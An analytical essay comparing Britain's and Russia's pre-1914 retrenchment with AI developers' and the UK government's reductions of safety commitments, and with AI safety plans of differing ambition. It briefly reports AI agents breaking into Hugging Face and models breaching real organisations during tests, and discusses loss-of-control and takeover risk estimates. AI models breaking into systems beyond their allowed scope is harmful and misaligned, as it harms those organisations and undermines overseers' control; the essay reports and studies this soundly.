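MacDonald and Parent base their judgement of the Middle East partly on how rarely conquest has succeeded there. No state in the region has forced another to cede territory since 1922, and minor land grabs have occurred about once a decade over the past fifty years. They are less confident about the allies. Most of the region's armies exist to protect the homeland and the government rather than distant sea lanes, and American assistance to the Middle East and North Africa still cost about $7.6 billion in 2023. Partners can also start wars of their own. Saudi Arabia intervened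 in Yemen while the United States was retrenching, with terrible humanitarian results.

MacDonald and Parent expected the United States to withdraw gradually, but warned that partners might draw it into an unwanted conflict and that unexpected events could change the outlook. The American operations against Iran in 2026 show that a state can have three of the four conditions in its favour and still return.

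### Britain's commitments in 1900

Britain between 1900 and 1907 is the best-known case of a great power leaving several commitments in a few years, and it used every method of exit on Robison's list. In 1900 it was fighting the Boer republics in South Africa, in a war that cost more than £200 million and required about 450,000 troops from Britain and its empire.

Britain was also finding its navy hard to pay for. In 1889 Parliament had adopted the two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy had to match the next two largest navies combined. Parliament put £21.5 million into new ships over five years (Portzer, Trejo and Shannon, 2020, *Lessons on Aging Gracefully*). France and Russia, the two powers that most worried Britain, then became allies, and France began building fast armoured cruisers that could hunt British merchant ships. Britain responded by laying down 35 armoured cruisers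 of its own between 1897 and 1905. Its naval budget rose from £20.9 million in 1897–98 to £36.8 million in 1904–05.

The Treasury began to resist increases in naval spending. In January 1901 the chancellor, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, wrote to Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, that a further increase of £2.75 million was too much to ask. Hicks Beach reminded him that the Treasury had agreed to every naval request for more than five years.

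### Settling with the United States

Selborne saw that the Americans could build a larger navy than Britain's if they chose to pay for it. Britain had already given way over Venezuela. In 1901 it signed a treaty giving up its old right to prevent exclusive American control of a canal across Central America. In 1903 a tribunal settled the border between Alaska and Canada largely as the Americans wanted, because its British member voted with them against the two Canadians. The British army then withdrew its garrisons from Halifax and Esquimalt, the naval bases on Canada's two coasts, and the navy ran down its dockyards there.

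In the Caribbean, the United States served as Britain's successor. It wanted the same things as Britain, such as open trade and no new European bases, and could enforce them. But it could not take over the defense of Canada, because it was the only country likely to attack Canada. Britain in effect abandoned its commitment to defend Canada and relied on the Americans not wanting to invade.

Canadians were furious about the Alaska boundary decision. Settlers can seriously obstruct a withdrawal, as the French in Algeria later did, but the Canadians had no votes in British elections and no other protector to turn to.

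By 1922, a generation after the settlement, the British government worried more about American power than Japanese power. Britain had helped America to rise, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, and Churchill now feared that the United States might gain complete mastery of the Pacific. But keeping a garrison in Nova Scotia would not have stopped the Americans from building ships, and Britain badly needed their friendship in both world wars.

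### Relying on Japan

In 1901 Selborne calculated that Britain and Japan together would soon have eleven battleships in East Asian waters, against nine French and Russian ones. Britain alone had four. The two countries became allies in January 1902. If either went to war with one power in East Asia, its ally would stay neutral, but would join the war if a second power joined the enemy.

Japan met both of Haynes's requirements. It feared Russia at least as much as Britain did, and its six modern battleships were all built in British shipyards. Japan destroyed most of the Russian navy in the war that began in 1904, above all at the battle of Tsushima in May 1905. Britain could then bring home the five battleships it had kept in China.

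The alliance also created a risk, because Britain would have had to fight if France had joined the war on Russia's side. Britain nearly fought Russia anyway in October 1904, when the Russian Baltic Fleet, on its way to Asia, fired on fishing boats from Hull. When the allies renewed the treaty in August 1905, each promised to fight even if only one power attacked the other, and they extended the agreement to cover India. Britain therefore increased its commitment to Japan in the same year that it brought its ships home.

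Britain handed part of its naval role in Asia to Japan through the alliance of 1902, and Japan later became its enemy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Rising Naval Challenger in Asia* (2012) treats Britain's heavy naval losses to Japan in the Second World War as a warning about how quickly a leading sea power can fall. The losses are weak evidence against the 1902 policy, because the alliance had ended almost twenty years earlier, partly under American pressure. But they show that a handover lasts only as long as the two states fear the same enemy. Once Britain and Japan no longer did, Britain had to defend its Asian possessions against a navy it had helped to build.

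### Settling with France and Russia

Under the agreement of April 1904, France stopped obstructing Britain in Egypt, and Britain accepted French predominance in Morocco. The two governments also settled quarrels over fishing off Newfoundland, borders in West Africa and influence in Siam. Each gave up claims it was unlikely ever to enforce, so neither lost much by the settlement.

France's motives matter for judging whether another state could repeat Britain's agreement with France. One theory was that the foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, wanted a new friend because Japan was about to defeat France's ally Russia. In the Foreign Office's 1907 *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*, the British official Eyre Crowe conceded that this thought might have encouraged Delcassé to persevere with the talks, but denied that it was his main purpose.

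Russia's motives are clearer, because it settled with Britain only after losing to Japan. In August 1907 the two countries divided Persia into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral zone between them. Russia accepted that Afghanistan was outside its sphere of influence, and both agreed to keep out of Tibet. British planners had thought that a war with Russia on the Indian frontier would require at least 100,000 reinforcements, which Britain did not have. The agreement made that war much less likely, though it did not rule it out.

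Portzer and colleagues doubt that the United States could copy this diplomacy. They argue that its rivals, China and Russia, want to overturn the existing order and will not yield to a coalition, whereas France and Russia in the 1890s were more cautious. The contrast seems overstated in Russia's case. The Russian government spent the years before 1904 expanding in Manchuria, and became willing to settle with Britain when it was weak. Britain's exit therefore depended partly on luck, including Japan's naval victories over Russia.

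Britain also abandoned one old commitment that had already lost much of its value, and got little in return. For most of the nineteenth century it had tried to keep Russian warships from passing freely through the Turkish Straits into the Mediterranean. In 1903 the government's defence committee concluded that free passage for Russia would be a nuisance but would not fundamentally change Britain's position there, partly because Britain now held Egypt and could protect the route to India without defending Constantinople.

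### Bringing the fleet home

Admiral Sir John Fisher became the navy's professional head in October 1904, largely because he promised to save money. Selborne had been telling his admirals to ask how much fighting power they could get from each pound, instead of designing ideal plans and then looking for the money. Fisher reorganised the battle fleets within months.

| Station | Battleships before | Battleships after |
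|---|---|---|
| **Home waters** | 8 | 12 |
| **Atlantic, from a new base at Gibraltar** | 8 (as the old Channel Fleet) | 8 |
| **Mediterranean** | 12 | 8 |
| **China** | 5 | 0 (recalled in 1905) |

The fleet at Gibraltar could join either neighbouring fleet. If we count it and the five ships from China as available for home defence, the share of these battleships within reach of Britain rose from about half to three-quarters. Portzer and colleagues cite a figure of nearly nine-tenths by 1907, which probably includes ships in reserve.

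Fisher also removed 154 ships from the active list, many of them small, slow vessels that had patrolled distant coasts. Their crews went to the reserve fleet at home, where each ship now kept about two-fifths of its full crew permanently aboard and could go to sea at short notice. The navy closed or shrank squadrons and dockyards in the Americas and the Indian Ocean. Giving up distant stations therefore freed resources for stronger forces at home, which is how supporters of retrenchment say it works.

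Britain's naval budget fell 15 percent, from £36.8 million in 1904–05 to about £31.4 million in 1907–08. Fisher had made his first plans with France and Russia in mind, and the Admiralty began to shift its attention to Germany only in the middle of 1905. After the Liberals won the election of 1906, the new cabinet demanded further savings. This demand was a major reason for the Home Fleet of 1907, which began as a way to combine the reserve ships. The savings did not last, because German shipbuilding pushed the budget up again, to over £51 million by 1914–15. Britain would presumably have had to spend even more if it had also been preparing to fight France and Russia.

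People in the places the navy left noticed its absence. When an earthquake destroyed much of Kingston, Jamaica, in January 1907, no British warship was near enough to help at once. American ships arrived first and landed sailors and marines. The British governor offended the Americans by asking them to leave.

### Opposition at home

The navy was divided over the cuts. Admiral Lord Charles Beresford, who commanded the Channel Fleet and wanted Fisher's job, complained that Fisher had stripped the Channel Fleet to build up the Home Fleet. Beresford's campaign led to a cabinet enquiry in 1909, and Fisher retired the following January. His successor kept the main parts of Fisher's policy. By then the scattered squadrons were gone and their ships had been scrapped, so even a hostile admiral could not easily have restored them.

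Outside the navy, newspapers and pressure groups had campaigned for a larger fleet since the 1880s. Portzer and colleagues credit them with making naval spending seem necessary rather than just desirable, and recommend that American naval leaders do the same. The campaigns did little to stop the withdrawals, because the ships were coming home, where the public could see them. But during the 1909 panic over German battleships, the campaigners helped push the government into ordering eight new battleships, which used up the savings from the withdrawals.

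Officials who had run the empire objected to particular bargains. Lord Curzon, a former viceroy of India, told the House of Lords in 1908 that the agreement with Russia was doubtful over Afghanistan and worse over Tibet and Persia. Australians and New Zealanders disliked depending on Japan for their safety. Australia responded by founding its own navy and New Zealand by paying for a battlecruiser, so both took on a small share of the naval defence work.

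MacDonald and Parent's 2011 article plays down domestic opposition of this kind, and Britain's exits from its commitments support that view. A Conservative government made the agreements with the United States, Japan and France, and a Liberal government later made the one with Russia.

The book compares Britain's declines of 1872 and 1908. According to Ma, the later retrenchment was stronger and took more forms. Britain ranked lower by then and had more possible partners, and its leaders no longer thought a retreat in one distant colony would endanger the rest of the empire. Those changes match the book's conditions well. But the book dates the second decline to 1908, after all the agreements and most of Fisher's reforms. British leaders evidently acted before Britain lost a rank, which supports Zelikow's view that governments respond to the decline they perceive.

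### The road to 1914

The most serious charge against British policy is that the agreements replaced old commitments with a worse one. The ministers who took Britain into war in August 1914 led a party that had won power eight years earlier by promising peace and retrenchment (Johnson 2017, *Peace and Retrenchment?*).

The agreement with France committed Britain only to diplomatic support over Morocco and did not mention an alliance. After Germany challenged the French position there in 1905, British and French staff officers began to discuss how their armies might fight together. In 1912 Britain moved most of its remaining Mediterranean battleships north, while France concentrated its own fleet in the Mediterranean. The two governments exchanged letters saying that neither had promised to fight, but France's northern coast now had few French ships to defend it. On 2 August 1914 the British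 cabinet promised to protect that coast from the German fleet.

At this last stage, a cut created a commitment. Britain saved ships in the Mediterranean by relying on France, which gave France a moral claim to British help in the Channel. Meeting that claim took few extra ships, since the fleet was going to face Germany in the North Sea anyway. It restricted Britain's freedom more, because ministers who wanted to stay out of the war had to explain why they would let German ships bombard a friendly country that had left its coast open.

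Michael Gordon makes a different complaint in a passage published as *Gordon (1974) on the ineffectuality of British Policy*. He calls British policy a "dangerous half-way adjustment" that brought uncertain commitments without the benefits of an alliance. A full alliance, he suggests, might have given Britain control over French policy and deterred Germany. He objects to how Britain carried out the settlement rather than to the decision to settle. His point about deterrence is persuasive, since German leaders could still hope in July 1914 that Britain would stay neutral. I find the claim about control less persuasive, because a firm promise might have made France and Russia bolder. Most Liberal members of the cabinet would also have rejected a formal alliance, so the policy Gordon preferred may not have been available.

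Britain also had reasons to fight that predated its agreements with France. It had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 and had for centuries opposed control of the Low Countries by a hostile great power. Germany's invasion of Belgium on 4 August united a divided cabinet, and only two ministers resigned. Britain might well have joined the war without the agreements, though probably later and with less preparation.

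Even a small effect on the chance of British involvement would have mattered, however, because the war cost the British government roughly £9 billion. If the agreements raised that chance by one percentage point, they added £90 million to the government's expected costs, about seventeen times what the navy saved in 1907–08. They also lowered the chance of war with France or Russia, both of which had looked likelier enemies than Germany in 1900. Nobody can measure either change precisely. But the money the agreements saved was far too small to justify them, so any defence of them has to rest on the wars they prevented.

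### Russia's two retreats

Russia got out of commitments in similar ways in the 1880s. Its war with Turkey in 1877–78 had damaged its finances, and Alexander III, tsar from 1881, avoided another war. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh and Britain prepared for war, but Britain and Russia agreed to survey the Afghan border and settled most of it in 1887. When the government of Bulgaria, which Russia had helped to create, stopped following Russian wishes, the tsar withdrew his officers and broke off relations but did not invade. Russia then borrowed heavily in France and allied with it, so Germany had to worry about a war on two fronts.

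The 2018 book counts Russia's response to its 1888 decline as retrenchment. Ma reports that Russian policy abroad achieved a good deal, while reform at home was slow and difficult. France in 1893 had the opposite experience, and MacDonald and Parent suggest different political cultures may explain the contrast. As in Britain, much of the pullback came before the year the book gives for the decline.

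Russia appears to have refused to retrench before 1904. It leased Port Arthur from China in 1898 and occupied Manchuria in 1900. In 1902 it promised to withdraw its troops in three stages, but completed only the first. Each commitment had made another seem necessary. Port Arthur needed a railway to connect it with Russia, the railway needed guards, and a group of courtiers with a timber concession on the Korean border wanted soldiers there too. Dropping any one of these would have weakened the case for the others, and MacDonald and Parent say this kind of dependence discourages retrenchment.

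Several Russian ministers wanted to give up part of Russia's commitment in the Far East. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, opposed the Korean venture, and Nicholas II removed him in August 1903. Late that year the war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, proposed returning Port Arthur and southern Manchuria to China in exchange for money and special rights in the north. The tsar preferred the advice of his courtiers and his viceroy in the Far East. British lobbies had to persuade a cabinet and Parliament, whereas in Russia a few people with access to the tsar could block a withdrawal. MacDonald and Parent may be right that interest groups seldom prevent retrenchment, but this group did so at a critical moment.

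The book nevertheless codes Russia's 1903 case as retrenchment, though less than the theory predicts. This makes sense if the case covers the years after 1903. Zelikow describes how Russia then scaled back its ambitions in East Asia, settled its long rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. He adds that MacDonald and Parent could just as easily have dated the decline to 1904 or 1905, years of defeat and revolution.

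The timing of Russia's concessions affects how much credit retrenchment should get. Russia gave up southern Manchuria because Japan had beaten it, so that loss was not retrenchment. Its later moves were more voluntary, including the agreement with Britain and a secret one with Japan in July 1907. Before the war, Japan had broadly offered to leave Manchuria to Russia if Russia left Korea to Japan, but Russia had held out for limits on what Japan could do in Korea. In the 1907 agreement with Japan, Russia accepted Japan's position in Korea and kept only northern Manchuria.

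## AI safety commitments that were cut back

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2023, two AI companies and one government have made prominent safety commitments and then reduced them. The prominence of the original commitments drew attention to these cases. An organisation that narrowed its goals quietly and did better for it would have attracted much less. Because the three cases were picked for their visibility, they cannot show whether narrowing commitments works, just as a list of famous fallen empires could not show whether retrenchment works.

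### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous enough, such as help make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the cutback, still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

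The pledge, like a guarantee to a distant ally, required little of Anthropic until a model came close to a threshold. In May 2025 the company introduced its third level of safeguards, which included automated filters to block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Its announcement of the new policy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), calls the cost of that step reasonable.

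Anthropic had left the safeguards for more powerful models largely undefined. It expected that some would be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. By early 2026 governments had done little, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also lacked reliable tests of how dangerous its models were. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The company also could not protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the most capable attackers. It cites a RAND report that describes this level of security as "currently not possible" and says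 it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy keeps the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

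The company kept the safeguards it already had. It also made three promises that depend on its competitors, two of which include a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close** | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
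| **Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk** | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| **A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost** | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A highly capable model here means one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. The two promises to delay will seldom apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise should rarely apply. A single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second.

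Anthropic also took on some new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other companies already create, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

Nobody took over the promise that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic would like it to be replaced by a system in which independent bodies decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but this falls far short of requiring them to stop. Of the three exits Robison describes for great powers, Anthropic's was closer to abandonment than to a handover.

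"Insolvency" describes Anthropic's position only loosely, because a company can always keep a promise not to build something, however little money or help it has. Anthropic could not be sure of both keeping that promise and staying among the leading developers, so it had to choose between the two commitments. Its choice was right only if the world is safer with Anthropic among those developers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic's being ahead helps safety, because other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the practices Anthropic spreads are still far too weak to be worth the extra speed. The case for the February change depends on which effect is larger, and neither writer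 measures them.

### How people received the change

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the new version, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

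In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had said that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter said Karnofsky was an exception and had been consistent. This account can be true even if the policy had an escape clause, because employees may have talked as if the clause did not exist.

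In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still counted them as broken, and thought the breach would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Gilpin worried about a similar loss of prestige for great powers. Losing trust is especially awkward for Anthropic because it justified the change by arguing that only collective action can contain the risk, and collective action requires companies to believe each other's promises.

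GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it judged that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. But it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

There is little sign that this had happened by November 2026, partly because Anthropic's main rivals had less to weaken. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 already presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. In April 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, but that was after its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also matched a later promise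 by Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Thresholds and pauses in 2026

Anthropic met several of its own goals. It launched its planned long-shot security research projects by April. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months before the target date in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company chose these goals and judged its own success, so this is modest evidence, but it shows that non-binding goals can still lead to completed work.

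Anthropic has narrowed its definition of a highly capable model twice since February. The test then was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), states that a model has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI.

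METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the increase to AI itself, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the threshold for dramatic acceleration already seemed to have been crossed.

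Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

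Anthropic's old policy included a pledge, since dropped, to have adequate safeguards before going further with a model that crossed a threshold. Under the new policy, when a model crosses this threshold, the company must get an outside review if it has heavily redacted its report, but it must delay only in the first two situations in the table. Anthropic also writes the definition itself and revised it twice in five months, though it published each revision with its reasons.

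Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the February change "The end of voluntary pauses", and Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. Yet Anthropic paused work at least twice later that year. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had admitted that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

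On 30 November, Amodei announced a second pause, which he said did not follow an incident. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

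For this one model, Anthropic did roughly what the old pledge would have required and held back until its safeguards were better. Unlike under the old pledge, though, Anthropic chose the standard itself and can decide in January that it has met that standard. The July policy adds only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its formal promises do not cover.

The delay also tests the company's reason for dropping the pledge. A developer that leads its nearest rival by 13 weeks would lose almost half of that lead in a six-week delay, and all of it in a pause with no end date. Anthropic can therefore make short pauses and refuse to promise long ones without contradicting itself. But the delay weakens any claim that competition leaves no room to stop at all. Investors did not seem to mind, since the company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, although a single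 day's price can move for many reasons.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

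A promise of compute should be easier to check than a promise of safety, but OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured or how it would allocate it over the four years. The promise also covered a fixed amount in a business that was growing very fast. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and tripled it every year, the team's 20 units would fall from a fifth of the total in the first year to less than 1 percent in the fourth, even if the company fully kept its promise.

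OpenAI apparently did not give the team led by Sutskever and Leike the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power, and that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent. These people may have been disappointed with the company, but their account agrees with Leike's.

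The evidence suggests that OpenAI withheld compute from the team without changing the team's goal. OpenAI had not said that four years was too ambitious, or that the team should work on an easier problem. It was also not short of compute in the way that Britain was short of ships in 1900. It was training and running other models throughout, and the team lost the competition for compute within the company.

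OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups, and kept some of the staff. John Schulman, another of its founders, took charge of alignment research but left for Anthropic in August 2024. Leike had gone there in May to lead similar work, so a rival took over part of the work OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI continued to publish alignment research, including methods for training models to reason about safety rules and for monitoring their reasoning. When it closed the team, it did not replace the 20 percent commitment with another figure.

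Anthropic announced its reduction on the day it took effect and published the new text and its reasons, so employees, customers and lawmakers could object or change their plans. OpenAI's promise lapsed without an announcement, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left and talked to reporters. Until then, anyone who counted on the work was relying on resources the team did not have.

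Letting a safety commitment lapse without announcing it is similar to a declining power's bluff. It avoids an argument at the time, but nobody else knows that the work needs doing, so there is no pressure to find a successor. Announcing a cut lets other people respond while there is still time, but it does not make the cut wise, and Anthropic's critics had good reason to complain.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz thinks this promise is partly lapsing. Both companies have given evaluators access, he writes, but have withheld some of it to protect their intellectual property.

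### The UK AI Safety Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was to test advanced AI systems for dangers including help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harms to society such as bias and misinformation.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It presented the change as a way to protect citizens and help the economy grow, and did not cite a shortage of money. Skilled staff and ministers' attention may have been scarcer than money, but the timing suggests a political motive too,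 because three days earlier Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris.

The institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gained a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. The government did not name a body to take over testing advanced models for bias. British regulators already enforced laws on discrimination and data protection, but that is different from examining a new model before its release. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was leaving out.

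The institute continued to fund and publish research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with partners including the Canadian government and Anthropic. That month its researchers and academic colleagues released a study of almost 77,000 people that measured how well AI models could change political opinions. In December it released its first public report on trends in the advanced models it had tested.

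The persuasion study casts doubt on how much the institute narrowed its work. Under its new name, the institute kept studying political persuasion, which is a harm to society rather than a weapon. Kyle himself said that the institute's work would not change. If it had done little on bias before 2025, the government mostly dropped a promise rather than existing work, and freed few staff. The new criminal misuse team then needed staff of its own, so it is doubtful that total costs fell, as retrenchment requires.

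## Narrower goals or more resources for an AI safety plan

Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government each cut back promises they had already made. People who write AI safety plans can choose in advance how much to attempt, and several recent plans differ mainly in that choice. Most of these writers worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They have limited time, skilled researchers, computing power and political will, meaning the willingness of companies and governments to make sacrifices for safety. The comparisons with declining powers are this report's, since the writers do not present their plans as retrenchment.

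### Solving, handling or avoiding the problem

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets out the choice of goals most carefully in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He starts from two aims, Safety and Benefits. Safety, in his narrow sense, means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems gain power that nobody intended them to have and end up dominating the planet. Benefits means having access to most of the good that could come from superintelligence, which he defines as AI far better than any human expert at almost every mental task. He counts missing Safety as failing on the alignment problem and describes three ways to avoid failure.

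| | What people build | How they use it | What they may give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding** | No superintelligent agents | They rely on narrower AI, or on improved human thinking | Speed, money and perhaps many of the benefits |
| **Handling** | Superintelligent agents | They use the agents only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or under tight restrictions | The agents' help with everything else |
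| **Solving** | Superintelligent agents | They can safely draw on the agents' main abilities | None of the main benefits |

Carlsmith's closest equivalent to cutting a commitment is Safety without Benefits, which he calls "costly non-failure" and would accept if necessary. But one of the benefits he cares about most is help with later dangers, such as checking whether the next generation of AI is safe. A civilisation that gives up superintelligence therefore also gives up some of the help it might need to stay safe. The world is avoiding the problem for now, but he doubts that this will last much longer.

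Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem is quite narrow. It does not require a developer to know how to build still more powerful systems safely, to keep pace with reckless competitors, or to make the world permanently secure. It also does not require an AI to share all the values people would hold after long reflection. Carlsmith expects safe superintelligent systems to help with whatever remains. He admits that their help may come too late, because a dangerous AI may already be loose, or a less careful developer may have more power than the one that succeeded.

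### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, starts from the means instead, and his *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks plans by how hard companies and governments are trying. He also worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends Plan A. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises that scenario's versions of the plans, which include a complete shutdown as Plan S. The last column below is an interpretation of what each plan gives up.

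| Plan | Goal | Means it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S: shut it all down** | Stop the development of superintelligence | Governments willing to enforce a ban for as long as it takes | The benefits of more advanced AI in the meantime |
| **A: coordinated slowdown** | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | A US–China deal, joint control of chip supply and audits of data centres | Ten years of faster progress, and much research secrecy |
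| **B: fight China** | Gain a buffer of time by sabotaging rival projects | A government prepared to risk conflict | The chance of an early agreement with China |
| **C: burn the lead** | Spend the leading company's head start on safety | A company with a lead and the will to use it | The lead, and any safety work that takes longer |
| **D: race** | Reduce the danger without slowing down | A few concerned staff inside each company | Extra time |

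Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports these figures and notes that he later raised his Plan A estimate to about 19 percent. Such a large, quick revision shows that the estimate is rough. The newer figures imply that raising the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by one percentage point would lower takeover risk by about 0.26 points. Technical work under Plan D would have to reduce the risk from 45 to 44.74 percent to have the same effect.

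The CeSIA essay argues that Greenblatt's ranking treats political will as fixed, when advocates could increase it. It estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate and suggests having at least as many advocates as researchers. The writer runs an organisation that does this advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The essay's evidence suggests that persuasion is slow. By its count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three had gone much further. It also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best persuasion methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

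Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, makes a more persuasive case for working on the means. The essay quotes him as saying that he once thought fixing misalignment would require very deep new ideas. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would remove much of the problem, but he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many of them companies have the time or will to carry out. If he is right, the commitment has become easier to meet, but the gap between it and the available means has still grown.

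Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is written for a single responsible developer, which he calls Magma. Until AI began to speed up AI research substantially, Magma would keep up with its competitors and spend most of its safety effort on preparation, including improving security, warning others about the risks, and getting ready to use AI for safety research. Clymer accepts three end points: AI systems that can safely take over from the company's human researchers, a long coordinated slowdown, or the company giving up its own frontier work. Magma therefore needs talent, computing power and a position near the frontier. It gives up early restraint and leaves the alignment of much more powerful systems to its AI successors.

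### Three tasks and ten units of means

An invented example shows when narrowing a plan's goals helps. Suppose a safety plan has three tasks, all of which must succeed. Each task's chance of success rises in proportion to its resources and reaches certainty at 5 units. The plan needs 15 units but has only 10, so it is insolvent.

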